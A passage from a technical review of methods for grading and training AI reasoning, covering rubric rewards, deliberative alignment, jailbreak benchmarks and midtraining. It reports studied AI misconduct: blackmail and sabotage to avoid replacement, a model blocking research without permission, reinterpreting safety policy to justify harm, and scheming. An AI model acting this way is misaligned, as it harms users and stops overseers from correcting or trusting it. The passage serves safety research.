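That comparison couldn't have detected the most worrying kind of bias, in which a rubric favours one conclusion. Because the assignment was random, each group would have argued for the favoured conclusion about half the time, so the two averages would have been roughly equal even if all 30 rubrics strongly favoured one side. A better test would measure the absolute difference between the two arguments' scores within each dilemma and compare it with the usual difference between two good arguments for the same conclusion. This is worth testing because the instructions let some criteria specify "a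 definitive answer", mostly in dilemmas where an AI system itself has to act, which are the ones that most resemble a coding agent's choices.

### Mentioning a reason without using it

A checklist of considerations can reward a trace that mentions them and then ignores them. The rubric for the Himalayan case has 45 positive points, but only two criteria, together worth 5 points, concern whether the conclusion fits the reasoning. A model could list every consideration, choose its conclusion at random and still earn up to 40 points. It might earn the other 5 by claiming that the conclusion follows from the analysis.

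Longer reasoning traces have more chances to mention something that earns credit. In several model families that *MoReBench* tested, the smallest model scored highest. *MoReBench* suggests this may be because small models spell out more of their reasoning. It also reports a score corrected for average length, in which a model that writes twice as much gets half the credit. Used as a training reward, the corrected score would discourage models from padding, but also from considering a second interpretation.

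Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SciGen-Verifier*, made coverage part of the reward. Their model checks whether a scientific image matches the instruction for it, and every case has an answer key. A rubric for each image lists checkpoints, such as whether a curve passes through the origin, and another model marks which of them the reasoning addresses:

coverage = checkpoints addressed / all checkpoints

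After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of reinforcement learning rewarded coverage and correct verdicts. The second rewarded correct verdicts, explanations and proposed corrections.

| Training | Correct verdict | Correct verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Fine-tuning and first stage | 83.6% | 77.2% |
| Fine-tuning and second stage | 82.7% | 78.5% |
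| All three | 86.3% | 81.8% |

Rewarding coverage makes sense here because the fine-tuned model failed mainly by overlooking evidence. It is unclear how much the coverage reward contributed, since the researchers report no run whose first stage rewarded only verdicts. They also concede that coverage is only a proxy and can reward incomplete reasoning.

One of the traces they print shows how. The instruction was to create an exam figure asking which of four acids is the most acidic. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the image because the text of the question was missing. Chen and colleagues' model considered the same point and passed the image because the question "is implied". That may be a defensible reading of "asking", but the trace gives little reason for it beyond calling this the common question. A coverage score could still credit the checkpoint, but the trace would get 1 for evidence on the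 three-level scale above.

### Checking whether the reasons made a difference

Unfaithful reasoning can satisfy even a strict grader, so the developer should test it by changing the fact that the agent cites. In a copy of the project, the notes would say that someone collected the fixtures by hand and that no other copy exists. The developer runs the agent several times in each version and calculates

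dependence = share of runs that delete with the original notes − share that delete with the changed notes

If the careful agent deletes old_fixtures in nine of ten runs with the original notes and one of ten with the changed notes, its dependence is 0.8. A guessing agent that deletes it in nine of ten runs either way has a dependence of 0. With ten runs of each version, the standard error is about 0.13, so the test easily distinguishes the two agents. Renaming the folder, as suggested for rule-based rewards, complements this test because the guessing agent relies on the folder's name.

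The change has to be consistent and has to be enough to alter a careful reader's decision. If the script is still in the project, the agent may find it and rightly distrust the new notes. A low score is also ambiguous when the agent has two sufficient reasons, because removing one leaves the other. The developer should then change both together. Running each prompt twenty times takes too much compute to do for every training example, so the test is more practical as a regular audit of a sample. It measures how the agent tends to decide on a prompt and can't prove that any one trace was faithful.

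A cheaper check is to take the reasoning away. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained one model to write reasoning for coding and maths problems and had a second, frozen model use it to produce the answer. A grader trained on 6,000 sets of sound and deliberately flawed reasoning gave each trace a quality score from 0 to 1. The frozen model also tried each problem several times with the reasoning and several times without it:

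uplift = success rate with the reasoning − success rate without it

reward = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift

The second term rewards reasoning only if it helps another model, however well written it is. It doesn't test whether the model that wrote the reasoning would have relied on it.

Success here means matching an answer key, which can penalize good reasoning when an instruction is ambiguous. Suppose the frozen model deletes the old_fixtures subfolder half the time without any reasoning and every time with it, but the developer wanted to keep it. Uplift is then −0.5. Reasoning with a quality of 0.92 gets a reward of −0.23, while reasoning with a quality of 0.33 gets −0.08, so the better argument for a defensible reading is penalized more. The developer could avoid this by measuring how often the second model acts on the reading that the reasoning supports, instead of how often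 it succeeds.

### Combining reasoning and behaviour scores

Write B for the behaviour score and Q for the reasoning score, both from 0 to 1. A developer could combine them in three ways:

- **Weighted sum.** The total is wB + (1 − w)Q, where w is the weight on behaviour.
- **Behaviour first.** Q only decides between responses with the same B. If B is always 0 or 1, 0.9B + 0.1Q has this effect.
- **Conflict rule.** The total is zero if the action contradicts the reasons, and the weighted sum otherwise.

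Suppose the script has broken. Deleting old_fixtures then loses data and gives B = 0, while keeping it gives B = 1. The table uses w = 0.5, and its last two agents are new. One keeps the subfolder without considering it and gets 3 of 12 points for its reasoning. The other makes the careful agent's argument for deletion but then keeps the subfolder, so it loses the two points for action.

| Response | B | Q | Weighted sum | Behaviour first | Conflict rule |
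|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes after careful reasoning | 0 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Deletes because of the name | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Keeps it without thinking | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Argues for deletion, then keeps it | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0 |

Both the weighted sum and the behaviour-first rule give the highest score to the response whose reasons had nothing to do with its action. Training on either would teach the model to write good arguments and to act well, without connecting the two. The conflict rule removes that incentive, but a response that deletes after careful reasoning still scores below one that keeps without thinking, unless w is below 0.4.

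Han and colleagues provide some evidence against a plain sum. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on coding tasks, rewarding an equal sum of success and quality gave an average of 51.6%, slightly worse than rewarding success alone (52.3%). Multiplying quality by uplift raised the average to 54.9%. The 0.7-point difference between the plain sum and success alone could be noise, because changing the number of attempts used to estimate uplift moved the result by more than a point. The gain from the full reward is more convincing because it appeared in both coding and maths for all three models they trained, ranging from 0.8 to 4.5 points.

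Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, put behaviour first. OpenAI's o3 wrote a solution to each of their problems, and they kept those whose final answer was correct. From these, o3 wrote factual criteria, which cover the intermediate and final results, and process criteria, which cover essential steps and valid logic. A response that meets every factual criterion gets full marks, and the process criteria count only if it fails one. This gave a better average than rewarding the final answer alone or having a judge rate the response against the reference solution. (The headline gains, between 5.4% and 8.4% over final-answer rewards with the 7-billion-parameter model, also depend on a technique in which the model revises its best attempt.)

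Bi and colleagues' rule is meant to allow correct solutions that take an unexpected route. This is reasonable in science, where a solution is unlikely to meet every factual criterion by luck. But an agent that guesses from a folder's name can easily be right by luck, and its reasoning would then not count under the rule.

During training, Chen and colleagues raise the weight on correctness and lower the weight on coverage as verdicts become more accurate. With ambiguous instructions, a model that had learned to pick the majority reading would look accurate, so the reasoning score would count for less just when it was needed.

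For interpretive choices, the conflict rule works best with a behaviour score that accepts every defensible reading. The either-reading rubric for the test folder does this, and it gives deletion a B of 1. With w at 0.5, the careful agent's total rises to 0.96 and the guessing agent's to 0.67, so the difference comes entirely from their reasoning. Behaviour first is still better for the few actions where a wrong reading does irreversible damage and the developer has decided on a single correct answer.

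The conflict rule has weaknesses. If a grader wrongly sees a conflict in 5% of good responses, those responses score zero. A model can also avoid conflicts by writing reasons so vague that they fit any action, so the grader should give zero when the trace reaches no definite conclusion. An agent that decides first and then writes matching reasons never triggers the rule, and only a test such as changing the notes can expose this. If dependence in the audited sample is close to zero, the developer should stop rewarding Q until the cause is clear, because they are rewarding arguments that don't affect what the agent does.

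## Training a model to reason from a cited specification

Developers usually give the reasoning criteria only to the grader, so the model has to learn them from its scores. In deliberative alignment, the developer instead trains the model on reasoning that quotes and applies the specification. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published the method in December 2024, and the company used it for its o-series models, including o1 and o3-mini.

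Constitutional AI also starts from written principles, but its training examples leave out the critiques that apply those principles. OpenAI argues that a model trained this way has to infer the rules from examples, so it needs more data and learns their boundaries less clearly.

### From policy text to training examples

The process starts with a model that has had no safety training and a set of prompts, each with a label for its safety category, such as self-harm or illicit behaviour. The detailed policy for one category runs to between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. The researchers therefore wrote a version of the specification for each category, with that category in full and the rest in summary. They made the training examples in four steps:

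1. **Generate.** The model receives the prompt, the specification for its category, and an instruction to cite the relevant passages. It writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. **Filter.** A judge model with the same specification reads the reasoning and the answer and scores them several times. The researchers take the lowest score, because any one run may overlook a fault, and keep only the examples that still score highly.
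3. **Remove the policy text.** They delete the specification from the prompt but leave the reasoning that cites it.
4. **Fine-tune.** The model learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from the original prompt alone, so it has to recall the policy from memory.

Suppose a specification for coding agents contains the clause "Delete a file only if the project can restore it." When shown the clause, a careful agent writes, "The policy allows deletion if the project can restore the file. The notes describe a script that rebuilds old_fixtures, so I can delete it." After fine-tuning, the agent should bring up the clause without being shown it when someone asks it to clean up a folder.

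In the earlier notation, where x is the instruction and its context, z the reasoning and a the action or answer, the two main steps are

generate: draw z and a from p(z, a | x, policy)

fine-tune: raise log p(z | x) + log p(a | x, z)

Taking the lowest score guards well against oversights. If a single run misses a fault 30% of the time, independently of the others, four runs will all miss it less than 1% of the time. It works less well when a clause has two defensible readings. Suppose the judge adopts a broad reading in 60% of its runs and a narrow one in the rest, and each time marks down reasoning based on the reading it didn't adopt. Reasoning based on the broad reading then survives four runs 13% of the time, and reasoning based on the narrow one 2.6% of the time. Most of the contested examples are lost, and if the model wrote equal numbers of each, the broad reading outnumbers the narrow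 one by five to one among those that remain.

Sometimes the researchers also had a label for the ideal response, which could be wrong. They told the judge that "another AI" had reached the conclusion in the label, and asked it to agree or disagree and explain why. This precaution is useful for interpretive choices because the judge can reject a label that penalises a defensible reading.

### Reinforcement learning on the answers

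During reinforcement learning, the judge still has the policy but is no longer shown the reasoning. OpenAI hides it to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning, a concern that also applies to other ways of scoring reasoning. Deliberative alignment is therefore a hybrid, with a filter that selects examples partly for their reasoning and a reinforcement learning reward that scores only behaviour.

In the folder case, the judge could reject the guessing agent's reasoning at the filtering stage. Later, both agents would get the same reward for the same deletion, so that reward would not help keep the cited policy connected to the choice.

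All the o-series models went through the fine-tuning stage. OpenAI added this particular reward only for o1 and o3-mini.

### How o1 compared with GPT-4o

The main results compare o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that doesn't write private reasoning before answering. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids disallowed content on difficult requests | 0.80 | 0.90 |
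| Resists the most effective jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Answers harmless questions that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Translates or transforms disallowed text when the policy permits it | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Answers other requests that the policy allows | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Follows the style rules for hard refusals | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Follows the style rules for self-harm | 0.04 | 0.92 |
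| Follows the style rules for medical, legal and similar advice | 0.28 | 0.65 |

o1 resisted more jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and also refused fewer harmless requests, so it did not improve simply by refusing more of everything. The result for transformations is the most relevant to interpretation. The policy bans some kinds of content but lets the model translate or summarise text that the user supplies, so the model has to decide which clause governs the request.

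These figures don't show how much deliberative alignment contributed, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. The self-harm result is especially hard to interpret. o1-preview, which had also been through the fine-tuning stage, scored 0.01. OpenAI says it rewrote the guidelines after training o1-preview, so it was testing that model and GPT-4o on rules they had never learned. A practical drawback of teaching a policy through training is that when the developer changes a clause, the model may keep applying the old one until it is retrained.

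### What each stage contributed

To separate the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a reduced version of o1-mini with safety data in neither stage, in one of them, or in both. The model trained with safety data in both stages did much better on disallowed content, style and jailbreaks than the model trained with none, although in this setup it also refused more harmless requests. Using safety data in only one stage gave intermediate results. OpenAI believes that fine-tuning gives the model a strong tendency towards safe reasoning, and that reinforcement learning then teaches it to use that reasoning more effectively.

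The experiment can't show that the reasoning made the difference. Fine-tuning trains the model on answers as well as reasoning, so removing the safety data removes both terms in the formula above. A better comparison would be to fine-tune one model on the full examples and another on the same prompts and answers without the reasoning. A third model, trained on reasoning that never mentions the policy, would show what the citations add.

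The researchers also tried putting the specification in the prompt of a model with no safety training. This model generally did worse than the one trained in both stages, particularly on style. However, the comparison favours training, because the prompted model had only summaries of the policies, as the full text wouldn't fit in its context window.

Varying the length of the reasoning gives better evidence that it matters. When the researchers let o1 reason for longer, it resisted more jailbreaks and followed the complicated style rules for regulated advice more closely. Its other scores hardly changed. But the extra reasoning may have helped o1 recognise disguised requests without making it better at applying the policy.

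### Citing a policy and applying it

OpenAI also measured how often the model's reasoning referred to the right policy. The researchers extracted passages containing the words "policy", "policies", "guideline" or "allowed", and asked another model which safety category each passage came from. The score is the share of prompts for which that category matched the prompt's label.

| Ideal response | No safety training | Deliberative alignment |
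|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Safe completion | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Comply | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The lower score for compliance is expected, since a model often doesn't need to mention a policy before answering a harmless question. The baseline scores above zero partly because the classifier accepted loose references, such as counting "illegal content is not allowed, so I will refuse" as a reference to the policy on illicit behaviour.

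Matching the policy category is a weak test of interpretation. For example, the policy on illicit behaviour allows historical descriptions of crimes but bans instructions for committing them. A model that applies the wrong clause still gets full credit for citing the right policy.

One of the paper's reasoning traces shows that a model can cite a policy without justifying its interpretation of the request. A user asks how to make a "high-fidelity disabled person parking placard". o1 reasons that "presumably they want a forged placard", recalls that the policy bans help with wrongdoing, and refuses. It is probably right about most people who would ask, but a film's prop maker might ask the same question, and the printed reasoning doesn't mention that possibility. Hardly anyone would dispute that the policy supports refusing to help with forgery, but o1 offers only "presumably" for reading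 the request as forgery. Under the six criteria for interpretive reasoning, this trace would get 0 for naming the live readings.

The generalisation tests have a similar limit. The researchers trained one version of o1-mini without any encoded or non-English safety examples, then tested it on both kinds of jailbreak.

| Safety training | Encoded jailbreaks | Translated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.44 |
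| English only, no encoded text | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| All data | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The training clearly carried over to unfamiliar forms of the same requests. But both tests count refusal as success, so a model that learned to refuse all encoded text would also score well. The researchers would need to encode and translate harmless requests too to find out whether the model's judgement carried over.

### Detailed rules or worked cases

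A specification can also include example cases for a model to learn from. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an instructor who wants an assignment in which students attack a simple website they host themselves. A rule against generating cyberattacks would block this, although the target is harmless. The researchers thought precedents might work better for such requests, so they compared a long safety code with a short one that came with example cases.

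They first put each version in the prompts of three open models. The table shows how often an automated jailbreak called PAIR succeeded.

| Model | No policy | Long code | Short code and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.4% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 33.6% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Deepthought-8B | 84.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |

Asking the models to reason about a policy made the two Llama models much easier to jailbreak. It helped only Deepthought, the one model built to reason before answering. The long code also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. The researchers suggest the code drew the models' attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

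Next, they fine-tuned the two smaller models on 500 examples built from harmful requests. They also trained a model on refusals without reasoning, a kind of control that the o1-mini experiment lacked. The table adds a second jailbreak, PAP, which uses persuasion.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
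| Bare refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning from the long code | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning from the short code and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Training on bare refusals gave the best protection in three of the four columns, but it also taught the models to refuse harmless requests indiscriminately. Training on reasoning from cases reduced helpfulness much less. The reasoning therefore did little to help these models refuse. Its main benefit was helping them distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, which is closer to the interpretive problem. The comparison is imperfect because some of the case-based examples contained no reasoning and others complied with the harmful request.

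It is also unclear whether the cases helped. Jin and colleagues shortened the code and added cases at the same time, without testing the short code alone. None of the case-based reasoning printed in the paper mentions a precedent. The results may only mean that small models perform better with short rules.

One trace from the model trained on the long code shows that a right answer can come with a wrong citation. The user asked how to move AK-47 rifles from Moldova to the Donbas region. The model refused, but it cited a ban on weapons of mass destruction, which rifles are not. The paper presents this as correct safety reasoning.

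The researchers' full method, case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), uses reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning. On each of the harmful training requests, the reward is

- −1 if the model complies
- 0 if it refuses without reasoning
- 1 if it refuses after any reasoning

A further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. CADA reduced PAIR's success rate from 44.4% to 20.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 84.0% to 76.2% on Deepthought. Both models also answered slightly more of the harmless XSTest questions, with Llama-3-8B rising from 88.0% to 89.1% and Deepthought from 88.8% to 91.2%.

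These are good results for 500 training requests, but they don't show that CADA is better than the full version of deliberative alignment, because the researchers never used the long code with reinforcement learning. The reward also checks only that some reasoning is present. The researchers chose this check because the reasoning behind correct refusals usually looked sound to them. An equivalent reward for the folder case would give full reward to "The folder is called old, so it is disposable", as long as the agent then did what the developer wanted.

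### Use since 2024

Other researchers have adapted the method for open models. *STAR-1* (2025) writes a policy for each of eight safety categories, drawing on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. It can assign a request to more than one category when more than one policy applies to it.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, addresses a different problem, scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. Scheming is disobedience rather than misreading, so even eliminating it wouldn't show that a model can interpret an unclear instruction well.

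OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes deliberative alignment as helpful but "not a complete solution". It warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave badly in new situations. The guessing agent is an example. OpenAI released test scenarios with the article, partly to check whether its models interpret the specification as intended.

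The GPT-6 Astra system card, from September 2026, still credits reasoning with helping models follow OpenAI's policies. Its main safety tests, however, score the model's behaviour, checking whether its responses and actions break those policies.

### When the clause itself is ambiguous

The clause "Delete a file only if the project can restore it" doesn't specify whether a restore script counts if nobody has run it for months. One agent reads the clause as requiring a documented way to restore the file, and deletes old_fixtures. Another reads it as requiring a working one, and runs the script first. Both readings are defensible, and both agents cite the right clause. The guessing agent could cite it too, and add that a folder called "old" must be easy to restore. All three agents would get the same score for citing the right policy.

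One of o1's traces shows how a model can handle such a conflict well. A user asked for a Spanish translation of a sentence requesting a story about sex with an animal. o1 recalled that the policy bans such content in any form but makes an exception for text the user supplies. It doubted at first that the exception covered translation, then concluded that it did, because a translation rewrites what the user provided and creates no new disallowed content. o1 chose between the two competing clauses it had cited by considering the exception's purpose, and a grader should look for that step.

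The grader also needs the text of the policy, because a model trained this way quotes it from memory. For example, o1's trace puts whole sentences of policy in quotation marks. If the model misremembers the wording, a persuasive argument may rest on a clause that doesn't exist.

Ambiguous clauses can also cause grading errors. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B was given the long code in its prompt and a question about the techniques of professional hitmen. It concluded that the code allowed an answer and began a general one about stealth and surveillance. The researchers call this a mistake, but their code permits educational discussion of crimes if the response gives no instructions, so a careful reader could defend at least a general answer.

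A citation records which text the model relied on. If agents keep citing the same clause for opposite decisions in similar cases, the developer knows to examine that clause. OpenAI lists such ambiguities, where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behaviour, among the usual reasons for updating its specification. *PolicyCraft* (2024), a study of how groups write policies together, notes that concrete cases help people see whether they disagree because a policy is ambiguous or because they want different things.

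Worked cases can then settle some of the questions the clause leaves open. OpenAI's specification pairs compliant with non-compliant responses to prompts that fall near a boundary. It also lists considerations for agents to weigh, such as avoiding irreversible actions and unpleasant surprises. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), the decision-maker retrieves past cases and selects the ones that apply. For the deletion clause, a pair of examples could show one agent running the script before it deletes anything and another relying on the notes alone. An agent with these examples would still have to decide whether an untested backup is like a script that nobody has run.

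A developer who adapts deliberative alignment for interpretive choices should change the filter, which uses the judge's lowest score across several runs. When the runs disagree about an example, that score doesn't show why, so the developer should read the judge's explanations instead. If one run found a real fault, the developer should remove the example. If the runs interpreted the clause differently, the developer should either clarify the clause or keep good reasoning for both readings.

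The developer should also check that the clause affects what the model does. The project notes can be edited in the prompt, but the clause is no longer there, and adding an edited version would only test whether the model follows new instructions. A more direct test is to train two small models on specifications that differ in one clause. One specification would allow deletion when the notes describe a way to restore the file, and the other only after the agent has tried that method. If both models delete old_fixtures equally often without running the script, the clause isn't guiding their choice, even if they cite it reliably.

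## Training on examples that explain the choice

Training examples can also give reasons in the visible answer, without quoting a specification. The explanations are not scored during training, but someone has to check them when building the dataset. This extra work may be worthwhile because correct actions alone rarely determine which rule the model learns.

### What correct actions leave open

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an agent on hundreds of tasks like the one with the test folder. In each, the agent deletes a subfolder that has "old" in its name and that a script can rebuild. At least two rules fit every example, and they lead to different actions only on folders outside the training set.

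| Folder | Rule 1: delete what is called "old" | Rule 2: delete what a script can rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| old_fixtures, which a script rebuilds (in training) | Delete | Delete |
| sample_data, which a script rebuilds | Keep | Delete |
| old_scans, the only copy | Delete | Keep |

More examples like the first row won't help. If we think of learning as weighing one rule against another, then

odds of rule 1 after training = odds before training × (probability of the examples under rule 1 / probability under rule 2)

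When both rules predict the same action every time, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, so the model keeps whichever rule it already favoured. An example on which the rules disagree would change the odds. So would a stated reason, because an agent that follows rule 1 is unlikely to write "I'll delete it because a script rebuilds it." A neural network doesn't literally compare rules like this, but the formula helps explain several of the results below.

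### Anthropic's comparison

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on right actions with training on right actions plus better reasoning. The researchers were trying to fix what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent does serious harm to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter account of the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in one fictional scenario.

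The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of responses. The table gives its average rate of misconduct on three tests, which cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct |
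|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action and better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

For the second row, a language model filtered out every response in which Claude took the unethical option. For the third, the researchers also added a passage to the system prompt while Claude wrote its responses. The passage described a model that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, admits uncertainty, acts openly and leaves final decisions to humans. They deleted it before training, as deliberative alignment deletes the specification.

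### Better reasons or better responses

The two sets of test-like examples differ in more than their reasons. The added passage also describes how to act, for instance by openly arguing against an unjust rule while leaving the decision to humans. Kutasov and colleagues print an excerpt from a response written with the passage, in which Claude plans to document the problem and "seek proper channels". In the excerpt written without it, Claude also refuses to commit sabotage, because doing so would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compares more detailed ethical reasoning with less detailed reasoning, and Claude's conduct in the examples probably differs somewhat too.

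The amount of data doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set. But, like the o1-mini experiment, the comparison lacks a control trained on the same responses without the explanations.

Research on other tasks comes closer to that control. *RoboTalk* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to coordinate several robots, with and without written rationales before the commands. Success on the training tasks was almost the same (83% with rationales, 82% without), but on new tasks it was 58% with rationales and 45% without. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) likewise found that models, especially small ones, did better on unfamiliar language tasks after training on labels with rationales than on labels alone. These results make it more plausible that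 reasons contributed to Anthropic's improvement, though neither study involved ethical choices.

### How Anthropic made the advice dataset

In the smallest and most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. One user runs cybersecurity for a power grid, where staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attacks now move faster than staff can approve responses, so the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number because it doesn't know the grid well enough. It suggests finding out why an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, and allowing faster automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

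The researchers made the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into sections.
2. For each section, they generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it.
5. Claude answered, with a passage in the system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

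Leaving out step 4 raised the misconduct rate to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, hardly better than no extra training. This is surprising because step 5 also uses a passage in the system prompt, which had been enough to reach 3% with the test-like scenarios. Asking for good reasoning evidently isn't always enough to get useful training data. Kutasov and colleagues don't analyse what the rewriting changed, so it may have improved the reasons, the advice or both.

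Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar pipeline for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also thought that critique and rewriting mattered most, and they recommend saving the most expensive model for that stage. They base this largely on experience, since they ran few controlled comparisons.

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's broader safety assessment, which is encouraging because the advice is so unlike the tests. Training on test-like scenarios generalized less well. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

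Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how well rewarding good reasons for interpretive choices would work. Kutasov and colleagues mention similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but they give no figures. They also turned extended thinking off in these datasets, so "reasoning" here means the model's stated reasons, which may or may not reflect how it actually made its choice.

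The tests are also about serious misconduct, which, like scheming, involves disobeying instructions rather than misreading them. A low blackmail rate doesn't rule out other misconduct. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. But in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a simulated research project that was open to ethical objections, and it blocked or changed the work without permission in 5 of 20 runs, though it told the team.

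### Giving the model the reasons first

A developer can also teach the reasons before the examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model reads synthetic documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it. In the formula, these documents change the odds before the model sees any examples.

The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical conversations in which the assistant states its tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explain these tastes by a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that explain them by a preference for American things. After the conversations, the first model favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions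 on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed weaker effects.

Training a model on choices without giving reasons may not teach it anything as specific as training that explains them. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes fine-tuning one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer southern ones. The two models then gave similar answers to political questions.

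The cheese result has been hard to reproduce consistently. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried it on six models, although they had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. They pointed out that documents praising affordability could make a model favour cheap things without changing what it learns from the cheese conversations. They therefore calculated

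extra effect = effect of the documents with the cheese examples − effect of the documents without them

Across 12 comparisons (six models and two values), the extra effect was clearly positive in six and marginal in one, and there was no clear effect in the other five. On Llama, it appeared for American things but not for affordable ones. Reasons can evidently change what a model learns from identical examples, but they don't do so reliably.

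### Results on agents, and which specifications work best

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. They wrote a specification about self-preservation that explains, for example, how fear of being replaced can distort a model's judgement. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations. In the tests, the model managed a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm.

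| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with private reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The middle row imitates only the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. These results have held up better than the cheese experiment. When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, they measured 3% and 11% for the last row. But the advantage may shrink with more data. When Li and colleagues increased the training set to as many as 80,000 examples, Qwen3 trained only on examples with private reasoning also came close to zero. The documents may mainly reduce how many examples a developer needs, which would still be useful where good examples are expensive.

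The documents also helped when the examples contained no private reasoning. On both models, training on documents and then on these examples worked better than training on examples with private reasoning but no documents. A developer who doesn't want to train directly on private reasoning can therefore still use documents to teach a model reasons.

Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third added many detailed subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three. Both longer versions led to less misconduct than the rules alone.

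The difference was clearest for what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful action.

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse is the closest thing to a misreading in these experiments. A rule's wording may seem to allow an action that its purpose clearly forbids, and a model that has learned the purpose will find that reading harder to justify. Some of these cases may be disobedience, though, with the model adopting a reading because it permits an action the model was already inclined to take.

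### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports much less success with a related method. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents about fictional AI systems that behave well, and a second copy on documents about systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and question-answering.

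On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two models trained on different kinds of documents scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the third. On agentic tests, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

The set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the conflict with Li and colleagues:

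| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discuss the model's own specification | Tell stories about AI systems in general |
| Next stage | Examples of the intended behaviour | Maths, coding and question-answering |
| Safety training afterwards | Yes | None |
| Reinforcement learning afterwards | None | Yes |

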